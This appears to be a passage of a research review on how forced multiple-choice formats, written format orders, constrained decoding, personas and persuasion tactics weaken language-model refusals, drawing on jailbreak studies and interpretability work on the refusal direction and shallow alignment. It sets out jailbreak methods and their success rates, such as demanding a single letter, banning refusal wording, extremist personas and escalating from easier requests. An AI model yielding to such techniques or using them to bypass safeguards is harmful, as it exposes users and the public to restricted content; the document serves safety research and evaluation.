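Safety researchers have also tested fixed formats with harmful content, but their results are hard to interpret. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests. When the requests were open-ended, no model failed more than 2.7% of the time. With multiple-choice versions, the failure rate was 6.5% for GPT-4, 20.5% for GPT-3.5 and 66.1% for Llama 3 8B.

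The multiple-choice test set a different task, so its higher failure rate does not necessarily mean that models refused less. The model read two finished replies to a harmful request, one that complied and one that refused, and had to pick the better one. A model that picked the wrong reply judged poorly but disclosed nothing that was not already in the question. Mou and colleagues also counted declining to choose as a failure, so more refusals can raise the failure rate. Llama 2 13B had a failure rate of 31.6%, of which 13.9 percentage points came from declining to choose.

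In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues tested whether models object when every option is wrong. They set simple sums with two wrong answers and told the model to reply with only A or B. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the right answer. GPT-4o got every sum right when one option was correct, but passed less than 1% of the time when neither was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 99% of the time when told that the right answer might be missing, and almost never otherwise.

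In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still always chose one, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, never did. When the researchers removed the instruction to answer with a letter, the four models in this test objected to wrong options more often.

Training to follow instructions seems to be part of the cause. Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time as a base model and 16% after further training. Another mathematics model, DeepSeekMath-7B, fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training but then rose to 100% after training on human preferences, so the right kind of later training can reverse the drop.

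Góral and colleagues also wrote 50 scenarios in which every option was unsafe or plainly wrong, for example two dangerous ways to use household bleach. The models again had to answer with a letter. The table shows how often they correctly declined to choose.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint that the options may all be wrong | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| No hint | 88% | 80% | 96% |
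| An order to choose one regardless | 68% | 60% | 82% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the model is ordered to choose, and that order lowered the rate of declining by 14 to 20 percentage points. This is fairly clean evidence that the strictness of a forced format matters, though a difference of 20 points is only ten scenarios. All three models still declined in most scenarios. The test has no open-ended version for comparison, and some of the options were just wrong, so declining them is not quite the same as refusing a harmful request. All of these models date from 2024.

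Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, compared open and multiple-choice versions of the same harmful requests on 14 models. The forced choice led to more harmful replies in most of the models, though the size of the increase varied widely. Adding an explicit option to refuse greatly reduced the effect in several of the more capable models, often to near zero. This suggests these models could still recognise the requests as harmful but lacked an acceptable way to decline within the format.

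### What does a multiple-choice safety score measure?

If fixed formats lower refusals, a multiple-choice safety test may be misleading. The clearest example is WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave the questions to two small models, with and without the answer options. For the open version, they rewrote questions that referred to the options and asked each question eight or ten times. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time in the open version, and Qwen3 8B about 1.3%.

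Both models almost never refused when the prompt restored the answer options and told them to reply with only a letter. This held even for questions that Llama had refused in most of its open runs. Llama answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it had never refused.

The score on such a test is a product of two shares:

score = (share of questions answered) × (share of those answers that are correct)

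When models answer almost every question, the first share is close to 1, so the score depends only on the second, which measures knowledge. A model with the same knowledge but no safety training would probably get about the same score.

Requiring a model to answer with a multiple-choice letter suppresses refusals well, which is useful for testing how much the model could reveal if its safeguards failed. But the score shouldn't be treated as evidence about the safeguards. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones.

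The comparison has limits. Only about 10% of Llama's open replies were refusals, so the format had few refusals to suppress. The two versions also differed in more than the answer options. The multiple-choice prompt gave the model the role of an exam assistant, while the open prompt told it to answer as accurately as possible. Further tests, including a study of the models' internals, suggest that the instruction to answer with a letter was the main cause of the drop in refusals.

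Epifantsev and colleagues cite four earlier studies as evidence that multiple choice weakens refusal: SG-Bench, Góral and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). Only Chen and colleagues gave models the same harmful requests with and without multiple choice and compared how often the models complied. Gringras also compared matched questions, but did not measure refusals in that experiment.

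Gringras tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open version. Three of the five tests measured safety in a broad sense, covering social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed). The other two measured knowledge and served as controls. The table shows the share of good answers across all five models.

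| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format can also change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Claude Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice questions (57.1% vs. 42.1%) but less often on open-ended ones (60.0% vs. 75.0%). One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer, while an open-ended question requires the model to come up with it.

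These differences could also come from the scoring. Software recorded the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another language model graded the open replies and may have been more lenient. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole measurement method and does not conclude that open questions make models safer.

In another of his experiments, including the answer options helped. Some applications split a task into parts, send each part to a separate model call and combine the results. When he ran multiple-choice questions through this kind of software, most of the calls that did the work didn't receive the options, and scores on the truthfulness test fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. When he restored the options for a sample of truthfulness and bias questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. So an application may give a model a different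 format from the one its evaluators used, even if nobody chose to change it.

### How far can the counts be trusted?

Many of these results depend on software that detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In the survey experiment, Wang and colleagues checked such a method against human labels, and it sorted only 55% of replies correctly. A small language model they trained on about 1,000 labelled replies got 99% right, and one trained on 80 got 96%. Gringras found that a keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

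Errors in counting refusals may differ between the two formats. When told to answer with one letter, a model may decline with "none" or an empty reply, which a list of apology phrases would miss. That would make fixed formats look more effective than they are. Counting "No," as a refusal, as in the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, biases the comparison in the same direction because it adds refusals to the free format.

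Some evaluators ignore the written reply and compare how likely each option letter is to be its first token, recording the most likely letter as the model's answer. This method cannot record a refusal unless one of the letters stands for it. Wang and colleagues found that its results differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases, partly because the model had refused in writing. Epifantsev and colleagues largely avoided this problem by checking whether a letter was the most likely of all possible tokens. But they checked only the first token, so they would have missed cases where the model gave a letter and then declined to go further.

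An attacker also gains less from a letter than from an explanation, because the letter only selects an option the user has already written. Chen and colleagues therefore did not count a bare letter as a harmful reply. In the WMDP experiment, by contrast, the model had to answer the open question in its own words and the multiple-choice question with a letter. A model that refuses the first and answers the second may do so partly because a letter discloses less, but the experiment did not test this.

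The most recent frontier models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the comparison of formats on them excluded refusals. Most direct measurements of refusals come from older or smaller models, and they disagree about the effect of greater capability. Larger versions of Llama 2 refused fewer survey questions than smaller ones. However, GPT-4 resisted orders to choose an answer where GPT-3.5 obeyed, and Llama 3.1 405B rejected unsafe options more often than GPT-4o mini did. Capability alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a current model will respond to a forced format.

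## Why can an order about format displace a refusal?

An order to answer with one letter can get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, even though the order does not mention safety. This is partly because training gives a model goals that can conflict and teaches refusal mainly as a way to begin a reply. Researchers also found that, inside two small models, the usual signs of a coming refusal were weak or missing when the prompt demanded a letter.

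### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why safety training fails, one of which is competing objectives. A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a message that makes these goals conflict. If a user asks for something harmful and orders a one-word reply, the model cannot give its usual full-sentence refusal without breaking the order, and its training penalised it for disobeying harmless orders. An order about style can have a similar effect. Models write refusals in formal, professional prose, so a demand for another style makes that wording less likely without mentioning refusal.

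The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, covers far more kinds of writing than safety training does. A model can therefore often work in a form in which it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues give unusual output formats such as JSON as an example. The request then never triggers a refusal, so there is no conflict between goals.

A forced format could displace a refusal because the order to follow it conflicts with the refusal, or because the format takes the request outside the reach of safety training. Adding an option to decline should bring refusals back in the first case but make little difference in the second. In the multiple-choice experiments by Chen and colleagues, an explicit option to refuse removed most of the format's effect in several capable models, which points to a conflict, at least in those models.

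Wei and colleagues tested competing objectives on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' safety tests. They paired each constraint with a control that had the same form but different content. The table shows how many requests each model answered.

| Added instruction | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| A required opening that sounds willing | 22% | 0% |
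| A required opening that is only a greeting | 6% | 0% |
| A ban on the usual language of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules turned into their opposites | 0% | 0% |

The controls suggest that the content of the order matters, since adding an arbitrary order had little effect. But 22% of 32 is only seven requests, and both models date from 2023, so the figures are historical. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the two categories and tests mismatched generalisation with combinations of known attacks.

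Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve either problem. They traced the conflict to what training rewards, citing InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Its training penalised it for moving too far from the base model, so even safety training had to trade refusal against staying close to ordinary text prediction. Mismatched generalisation could get worse with scale, because larger models gain abilities that nobody thought to cover in safety training. They could test these ideas only from outside, since neither company had released its model's weights.

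### Why the first few tokens matter so much

In many models, safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models from which Meta and Google had made them. At each position in a reply, they measured how far the two versions disagreed about the next token:

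D = Σ p_chat(t) × log( p_chat(t) / p_base(t) )

The sum runs over every token t that could come next. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two versions' probabilities match for every token, and it grows as the probabilities differ more.

Qi and colleagues calculated D at each token of harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had given to 330 requests. D was much larger at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of each harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more.

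Conversely, starting a reply with a refusal makes harmful content less likely, even in a model without safety training. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no such training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. That rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, when its reply had to continue from a stock refusal. For Gemma's base version, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. In ordinary text, an apology rarely leads into a set of instructions, and base models have already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore prevent most harmful replies by making the model likely to begin with an apology.

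According to Qi and colleagues, two features of training encourage this shortcut. First, people who write example refusals begin with the refusal, and it would be odd to start by helping and then stop. Second, later training rewards or penalises the model's own replies. If those replies nearly always begin with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different beginning.

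Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. When a model trains on an example refusal, the push on each correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. With invented numbers, if the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, and a word near the end 0.95 because the preceding words make it obvious, then 1 − p is 0.95 for the first word and 0.05 for the later one, so most of the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

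Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two common training methods. They also checked the assumption behind it on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions. But the proof assumes that this probability comes close to 1, and Lyu and colleagues regard about 0.5 as high for ordinary prose. At 0.5, their bound on the training signal is too loose to guarantee anything, so the proof explains a tendency but does not show how strong it is in a real model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the same pattern instead to early tokens' shorter chains of dependence in the training calculation, which give them stronger signals.

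Shallowness persists in models newer than Llama 2 and the first Gemma. *ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, treats it as a known property of current models and reports a training method that moves the decision whether to refuse into an assessment written before the reply.

If refusals depend on how a reply opens, very few words are involved. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to the 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma's began 96.7% with a single phrase. Any instruction that makes those phrases unlikely removes most of the model's usual ways to refuse.

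A required opening replaces the words that would normally begin a refusal, but the model can still refuse in the second sentence. A one-letter format is more restrictive because the first token is the whole answer. The model can decline after that token only by breaking the format and writing more.

### Software limits and written orders

A format can come from software or from a sentence in the prompt, and the two affect refusals differently. In an invented example, a user asks a true-or-false question about something the model should withhold. Without any constraint, the next token has a 0.70 probability of starting a refusal, 0.05 of being "True", 0.03 of being "False", and 0.22 of being anything else.

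Now suppose that software allows only "True" and "False". It removes every other token and rescales the two that remain so that they add up to 1:

p(True) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03) = 0.625

p(False) = 0.03 / (0.05 + 0.03) = 0.375

The probability of a refusal is now exactly zero because the software discards that part of the model's result. The model's own calculation still puts a refusal ahead, 0.70 to 0.08.

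*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes how common software implements constrained decoding. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted output. The software turns the schema into a set of states, each with a list of tokens that may come next. Before the model's scores are converted to probabilities, the software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The conversion raises e to the power of the score, so a forbidden token gets a probability of zero.

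A written order offers no such guarantee, because it only changes the prompt from which the model calculates its probabilities. The last column of the table shows one possible result, again with invented numbers.

| Next token | No constraint | Software limit | Written order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a refusal | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "True" | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.42 |
| "False" | 0.03 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
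| Anything else | 0.22 | 0 | 0.08 |

The model in the last column still refuses one time in five. With different training it might almost never refuse, or refuse nearly every time, as GPT-4 did when researchers ordered it to take sides on political propositions. The written order can also change the ratio of "True" to "False", because the model reads it as part of the question, while the software limit leaves that ratio at five to three.

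The constrained output alone shows a moderate preference for "True" and no sign of the refusal, so a developer who builds a yes-or-no tool may never learn that the model would have declined. Imposing this kind of limit requires control over how the software runs the model, so an attacker who can only type in a chat window has to rely on written orders.

Li and colleagues found a harmless version of the same problem in a working product. Their system used an open-weight model that could call tools, such as a search engine, by writing a special tag. When they also required the final answer to fit a JSON schema, the model stopped calling tools, even for tasks that needed outside information, and gave well-formed answers without it. With the schema off, it called tools normally. They traced the failure to the token filter, which blocked the tag because it did not fit the schema. Splitting the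 work into two passes, with tools first and formatting second, restored the calls.

As with the tag, the model cannot produce a refusal if the schema has no place for one, however strongly its training favours refusing. Li and colleagues also hypothesise that models may themselves give format priority over action, but the filter is enough to explain the missing calls.

### What a demand for a letter does inside a model

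A model given a written order can still refuse, so the filter does not explain why the order works. Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the reason inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using the hazardous-knowledge questions of the WMDP test. Both models sometimes refused these as open questions but almost never did when told to answer with a letter. For Llama, the researchers grouped the questions by how many of its ten open replies to each were refusals, and focused mainly on those with six or more.

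A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 in Qwen3 8B. Each layer takes a long list of numbers, the activation, and adds to it. Only the final activation determines the next token, but the earlier ones can show how the model arrives at it.

#### Reading the next token layer by layer

Epifantsev and colleagues used a technique called the tuned lens, which estimates what the model would write if it stopped at a given layer. It trains a small translator for each layer, which converts that layer's activation into the form that the last layer would normally produce:

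p_ℓ(t) = softmax( W · norm( A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ ) )_t

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and A_ℓ and b_ℓ make up the translator. The model's own final steps then rescale the result (norm), give every token a score (W), and turn the scores into probabilities (softmax).

The researchers tracked refusals by the first token of the reply. For Llama they used "I", which began 99.5% of its refusals to the open questions and 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen they used "I" and "As", which together began 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies.

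| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct letter becomes likely (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| The refusal token builds up (open question) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

In the open version, the probability of the refusal token rose gradually, and it rose more for questions the model usually refused. In the multiple-choice version, it stayed near zero in every layer, while the probability of the correct letter rose steeply within a few layers. The letter's probability rose in the same way whether or not the model usually refused the open question.

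Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this as the model reaching a letter quickly, before a slower refusal can build up. Their layer numbers do not quite fit that explanation. In Llama, the refusal token begins to rise at layer 11 in the open version, four layers before the letter appears in the letter version. If the letter shut out refusal only by arriving first, some sign of refusal should be visible there between those layers, and there is none. The order seems instead to weaken the refusal before the model has settled on any letter.

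#### The refusal direction

Another measurement supports that reading. It depends on the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average activation from the other:

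r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

They calculated such a difference at many layers and positions and kept the one that controlled refusals best. Removing it from a model's activations made the model answer harmful requests it had previously refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it might be dangerous.

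Epifantsev and colleagues built their own version of r from requests that the model had refused and requests that it had not. They then measured how closely the activation h for each WMDP question lined up with it:

cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the values at layer 11 of Llama, where the refusal direction was clearest.

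| Input | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests, for reference | about 0.34 |
| Questions Llama mostly refused, in open form | about 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | about 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless requests, for reference | about 0.03 |

The multiple-choice version cut the cosine to about a third and left it almost the same for hazardous questions as for harmless ones. Removing the direction hardly changed which letters Llama chose, so the model does not seem to need it to answer.

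Even in open form, though, these questions scored far below the plainly harmful requests, so the format order had only a weak refusal signal to displace. The same order might be less effective with a request that the model treats as obviously harmful, but this experiment did not test one.

#### Switching off parts of the model

Measurements like these show only that two things occur together. To test whether one causes the other, Epifantsev and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the scores of the four answer letters and switched off the top ten.

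On questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten random heads from the same layers changed very little.

This is evidence that letters and refusals compete, but the recovery is modest, and some of it may occur only because probabilities must add up to 1, so making the letters less likely makes other tokens more likely. The random heads do not rule this out, because switching them off did not make the letters less likely. The chosen heads are also at about layers 24 to 31, too late to have caused the low cosine at layer 11. They may help make the letter more likely than a refusal in the final layers, but something earlier in the model must have weakened the refusal.

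In Qwen, the same intervention left the letters largely intact and did not restore the refusal token. The same was true of Llama under the strict system prompt that demanded a letter, the condition that matters most for priming. The causal result therefore holds for only one model, under a milder version of the order.

#### Options, role or order?

The last experiment separates the differences between the multiple-choice prompt and the open one. Epifantsev and colleagues split the instructions into a role sentence, introducing a multiple-choice question with one correct option, and a format order to answer with only the letter. They tested the question with no instructions, with the role sentence alone, and with both. They put the instructions in either the system prompt or the user's message, and wrote three versions of each. Every prompt included the four options.

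Llama mostly refused 154 questions in open form but answered them correctly as multiple choice. For these questions, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5 without the format order, and between 0.34 and 0.52 with the role sentence alone. Adding the format order lowered that probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The three wordings had similar effects. Qwen showed the same pattern, though on only 40 questions.

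The options alone left much of the refusal in place, but the order to give only a letter removed most of it. This is the study's clearest result, and it doesn't depend on any theory about layers or heads. In these two models, it made no measurable difference whether the order came from the developer in the system prompt or from the user in a message.

The experiment did not include the format order without the role sentence, or on a question without options. The refusal figures are probabilities of a particular first token, so they would miss a refusal that began with another word. They were checked against real refusals only in the open version.

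The evidence from Qwen is weaker throughout. Its cosines were close to zero in both formats, and its sample of refused questions was small, with only 40 answered correctly and 27 answered wrongly. Both models are small and answered without reasoning first. A model that reasons can consider a request before it writes the first token of its reply, so the opening may matter less. But a format order might also influence the reasoning, which Epifantsev and colleagues did not test.

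### Does refusal depend on one mechanism?

The result about letters would carry over to other kinds of priming if every jailbreak weakened the same direction. Arditi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different attack, which adds a string of apparent gibberish after a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, the string reduced activity along the refusal direction to the level seen with harmless requests. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted from the request to the gibberish. A format order might draw attention away from the request in the same way, though Epifantsev and colleagues did not examine this. Arditi and colleagues studied only one string in one small model, and they warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, while what it represents may be something else, such as harm or danger.

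In a later paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness that is separate from the one for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing its judgement of harm. A model can therefore judge a request to be harmful and still answer it.

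In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B while the models read three types of successful jailbreak. A persona left the harm signal high but lowered the refusal signal. Rewriting a request to sound innocent did the opposite, and disguising it as program code lowered both. Both signals came back strongly during the replies to the persona and rewritten requests, but by then the models were already answering.

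A one-letter reply ends before a late safety signal can affect it, as it might in a longer reply, and a letter contains nothing harmful for the model to recognise. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found a readable safety signal deep into harmful replies, especially at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. So safety training's effect on the output can fairly be called "shallow", but the model's recognition of harm can last much longer.

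Researchers also disagree about whether one direction is enough to describe refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. It reports these cones in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and false refusal in three models. These covered harmful requests as well as requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B the directions were clearly different, with cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and some close to zero. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and mainly the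 style of the refusals varied. Removing the direction for harmful requests almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests.

A model that keeps a discount code in its system prompt secret is following a developer's instruction, and the code is not dangerous. None of the 11 categories covers this kind of secret, and WMDP contains only hazardous knowledge. An order about format might displace both kinds of refusal, but the internal evidence concerns only refusals of harmful requests.

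Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) concluded in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that different jailbreaks may share a mechanism. They studied 25 types, including orders about style and JSON output, and calculated how the effective ones shifted the activations of four chat models. They then subtracted the shift for one type while the model was processing another. Whichever type the shift came from, at most about 14% of previously successful attempts still succeeded on average, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. They also found that effective jailbreaks usually made a request look less harmful to the model, although a larger drop in apparent harmfulness did not reliably mean a more successful attack.

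Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, and that a single straight direction cannot capture many of these features. Using 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods on five models, they trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The best classifiers reached at least 70% accuracy on methods in the training data, and over 80% in three of the models. On a method left out of the training data, accuracy was often worse than guessing.

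Both results can be true. Joad and colleagues found that pushing a model towards refusal works much the same way whichever direction is used, so a correction that stops many attacks does not prove the attacks had one cause. The classifiers are better evidence about causes because they had to identify what made each attack succeed. Ball and colleagues also studied chat models that were older and had weaker safety training than most of those Kirch and colleagues used.

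Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, explain one successful attack at a time instead of looking for a general cause. They compare the model's activations on the jailbreak with those on the plain request, then copy small, interpretable pieces from the plain version into the jailbreak version until the model refuses again. In a Llama chat model this took six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. The important changes were at the tokens of the request in early layers, and almost all at punctuation and the markers that follow the user's message in later layers. Nobody has yet applied this method to a bare format order, where it could show whether demanding a letter as the answer changes how the model reads the question or only how it prepares the reply.

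Differences between models may also result from chance in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with a billion parameters each. The base models came from 25 sets of training data, with three pretraining runs per set that differed only in random starting point and data order. The researchers safety-trained two copies of each base model, with the examples in a different order for each copy, and tested all 150 resulting models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

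Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. The attack template that worked best on one model remained the best in 67% of comparisons when only the safety training changed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

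These models are far smaller than any current product, but the result is still a reason for caution about Epifantsev and colleagues' comparison, which includes only one Llama model and one Qwen model. The clearer effect in Llama could come from its design, its safety training or chance variation in a single pretraining run, and comparing two models is not enough to determine which.

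## Do roles and games work better than a direct request?

A persona can extract far more restricted content than a direct request if the character would be willing to answer. A neutral role, such as a student, sometimes extracts less than asking directly. The evidence on games and fictions is weaker because most tests combine them with other techniques.

### The assistant as one character among many

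A required answer format leaves the model in its usual role, but a persona, a fiction or a game can replace that role. A base model can write as a doctor, a pirate or a criminal, and later training teaches it to write as one character, the assistant. If the model has learned refusal as something the assistant does, it may not refuse when it plays someone else.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's activations over its replies and compared them with its activations when it answered as itself:

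a = (mean activation as the assistant) − (mean activation across the other roles)

The Assistant Axis is a direction in the model's activations, like the refusal direction. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its assistant character. The roles differed from one another mainly along a direction close to this axis. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The three models arranged the roles in almost the same way.

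Training holds models only loosely near the assistant end. In simulated conversations, they stayed there when the topic was coding but drifted away when it was emotional problems or the model's own awareness, even without an attack. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, and the model's previous position mattered less. A single message that sets up a persona could be enough to move it.

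The assistant character may also be weaker in some languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the vector for this character was about half as long in languages with little training text as in those with the most.

### Willing characters and neutral ones

Lu and colleagues also compared personas with direct requests. They used 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a persona likely to comply with it, such as an extremist. The three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona, and 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone.

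The gap is very large, but it may not carry over to a chat window. The researchers put the personas in the system prompt, which has more authority than a user's message. Some questions also asked for opinions or plans that the character would naturally have, so a model could give a harmful answer just by playing the part well, without revealing a password or a dangerous procedure.

To test whether the move away from the assistant caused the harmful answers, Lu and colleagues changed the models' activations directly. Pushing them towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. In a second method, called activation capping, the researchers intervened only when a model had moved too far:

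h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it. If the position is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

Distance from the assistant is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, a model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further the role had moved it from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, but distance accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

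Fiction on its own seems to have a smaller effect. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) reports success rates of 1.5% for direct requests and 12% after a language model simply rewrote them as narratives.

A neutral role may not help at all. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven persuasion tactics on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations, they asked the models how to make regulated substances, comparing each tactic with a control prompt of similar length and tone. One control was the direct request, and four others told the model it was a chemistry student. The table shows how often the models complied.

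| Role given to the model | Tactic | Without the tactic | With the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | An easier request first | 47% | 83% |
| Student | Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Student | Shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Student | Flattery | 19% | 26% |
| Student | Social proof | 57% | 76% |

The direct request worked better than three of the four student versions, even after the researchers added a persuasion tactic to them. The exception, the control for social proof, also presented the subject as normal coursework, so its higher rate may have nothing to do with the role. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the role may not have lowered compliance in the other three.

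Two differences could explain why personas did so much better in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Their models almost never answered the direct question, so adding a persona could hardly make them answer less often. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models would discuss only some of the time. The characters also differed, since an extremist has a motive to give a harmful answer and a chemistry student has no particular reason to break the rules.

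Small details within a scene can matter more than the role. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports on two versions of a scene in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same student role. For one steroid, the model complied 6% of the time when a stranger in the scene asked the question and 66% of the time when the character's sister did. Testing only one wording of a role-play could therefore make the technique look useless or very effective.

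These rates also count partial help. Some replies that counted as compliance left out exact measurements or temperatures (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*).

### A small request before a larger one

The most effective tactic in the table was asking for something easier first. PIAtlas classifies this as social engineering, but it resembles priming in the everyday sense because an earlier exchange prepares the model for a later request.

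The effect was even stronger in an older model. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user. It complied with the direct request 19% of the time, but always complied after first agreeing to use a milder insult. Overall, the study's seven persuasion tactics raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% across two kinds of request and 28,000 conversations.

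Psychologists explain this effect in people by a desire to be consistent. The explanation may be simpler for a language model. Its first compliant reply stays in the prompt, and a model that has just written one insult is more likely to write another. Miao and colleagues found that mildly harmful earlier replies lead to more harmful later ones, which fits this explanation.

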